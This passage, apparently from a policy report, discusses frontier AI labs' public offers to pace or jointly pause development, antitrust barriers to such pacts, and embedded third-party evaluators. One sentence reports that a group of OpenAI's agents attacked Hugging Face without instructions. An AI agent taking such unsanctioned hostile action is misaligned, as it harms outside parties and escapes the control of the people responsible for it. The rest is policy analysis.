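The dispute over credit also showed that a developer whose staff use a competitor's model may be giving that competitor information without either side intending it. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

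### Offers to slow down

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic repeated the offer. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought one developer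 pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front.

At the end of July, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They ask the US government to back international work on technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

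John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly to help make it common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. He wanted companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that coordination would work only if it were international and could make things worse if done badly. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

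In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a joint limit on their pace of development that third parties could verify. They did not see this as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

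On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gives two reasons. AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that it follows its safety commitments and report incidents.
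2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the heads of the other leading developers publicly supported the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

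These statements fit a game in which each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would too. They may also help a little, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a small rise in trust can make stopping possible. But a developer that intended to keep racing could say the same things just as easily, and would gain if its rivals believed it. Altman endorsed a slower pace only a week after OpenAI's race to solve Navier–Stokes ended. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their support would otherwise look like an attempt to get favorable regulation.

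Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is better evidence, because it gives outsiders access that Anthropic could have refused. It need not contradict the two-developer game, in which neither developer wants to disclose first, because in that game a rival sees whatever a developer discloses. Embedded evaluators see much more than they publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. The commitment shows that a leading developer will accept close monitoring by a third party, but not that it would let competitors see the same information.

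Even developers that sincerely want to slow down might do so only briefly. Amodei would limit a slowdown among democratic countries to the length of their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese developers pull ahead. On this view, American developers need an accurate estimate of a rival's capability to know how long they could safely pause, so monitoring is important even to people who want to go slower. Evidence that China was close behind would shorten the pause.

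### Legal obstacles to a joint pause

Developers that want to slow down together also risk breaking US antitrust law. Felstead explains that an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn without considering its purpose. A developer that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, but competitors that sign a formal pact could face years of litigation and triple damages.

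Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible by helping developers trust each other, but they also increase the legal risk because they are evidence of an agreement. An arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend. Even then, one company's failed test could lead the others to hold back their products, which a court might see as a joint restriction.

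Safety may not be an adequate defense in an antitrust case. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward agreements that address catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers could still reasonably advise it not to sign an agreement with rivals.

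It is hard to learn much from the absence of a pact, because companies that now decline to sign may distrust their rivals, fear exposure, doubt the danger or be following legal advice. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no developer stopped. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

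Congress could remove most of the legal problem by requiring developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds, because developers who stopped to obey a law would not be conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will do so soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use the inquiry to say which kinds of joint pause they would judge by their effects instead of condemning outright.
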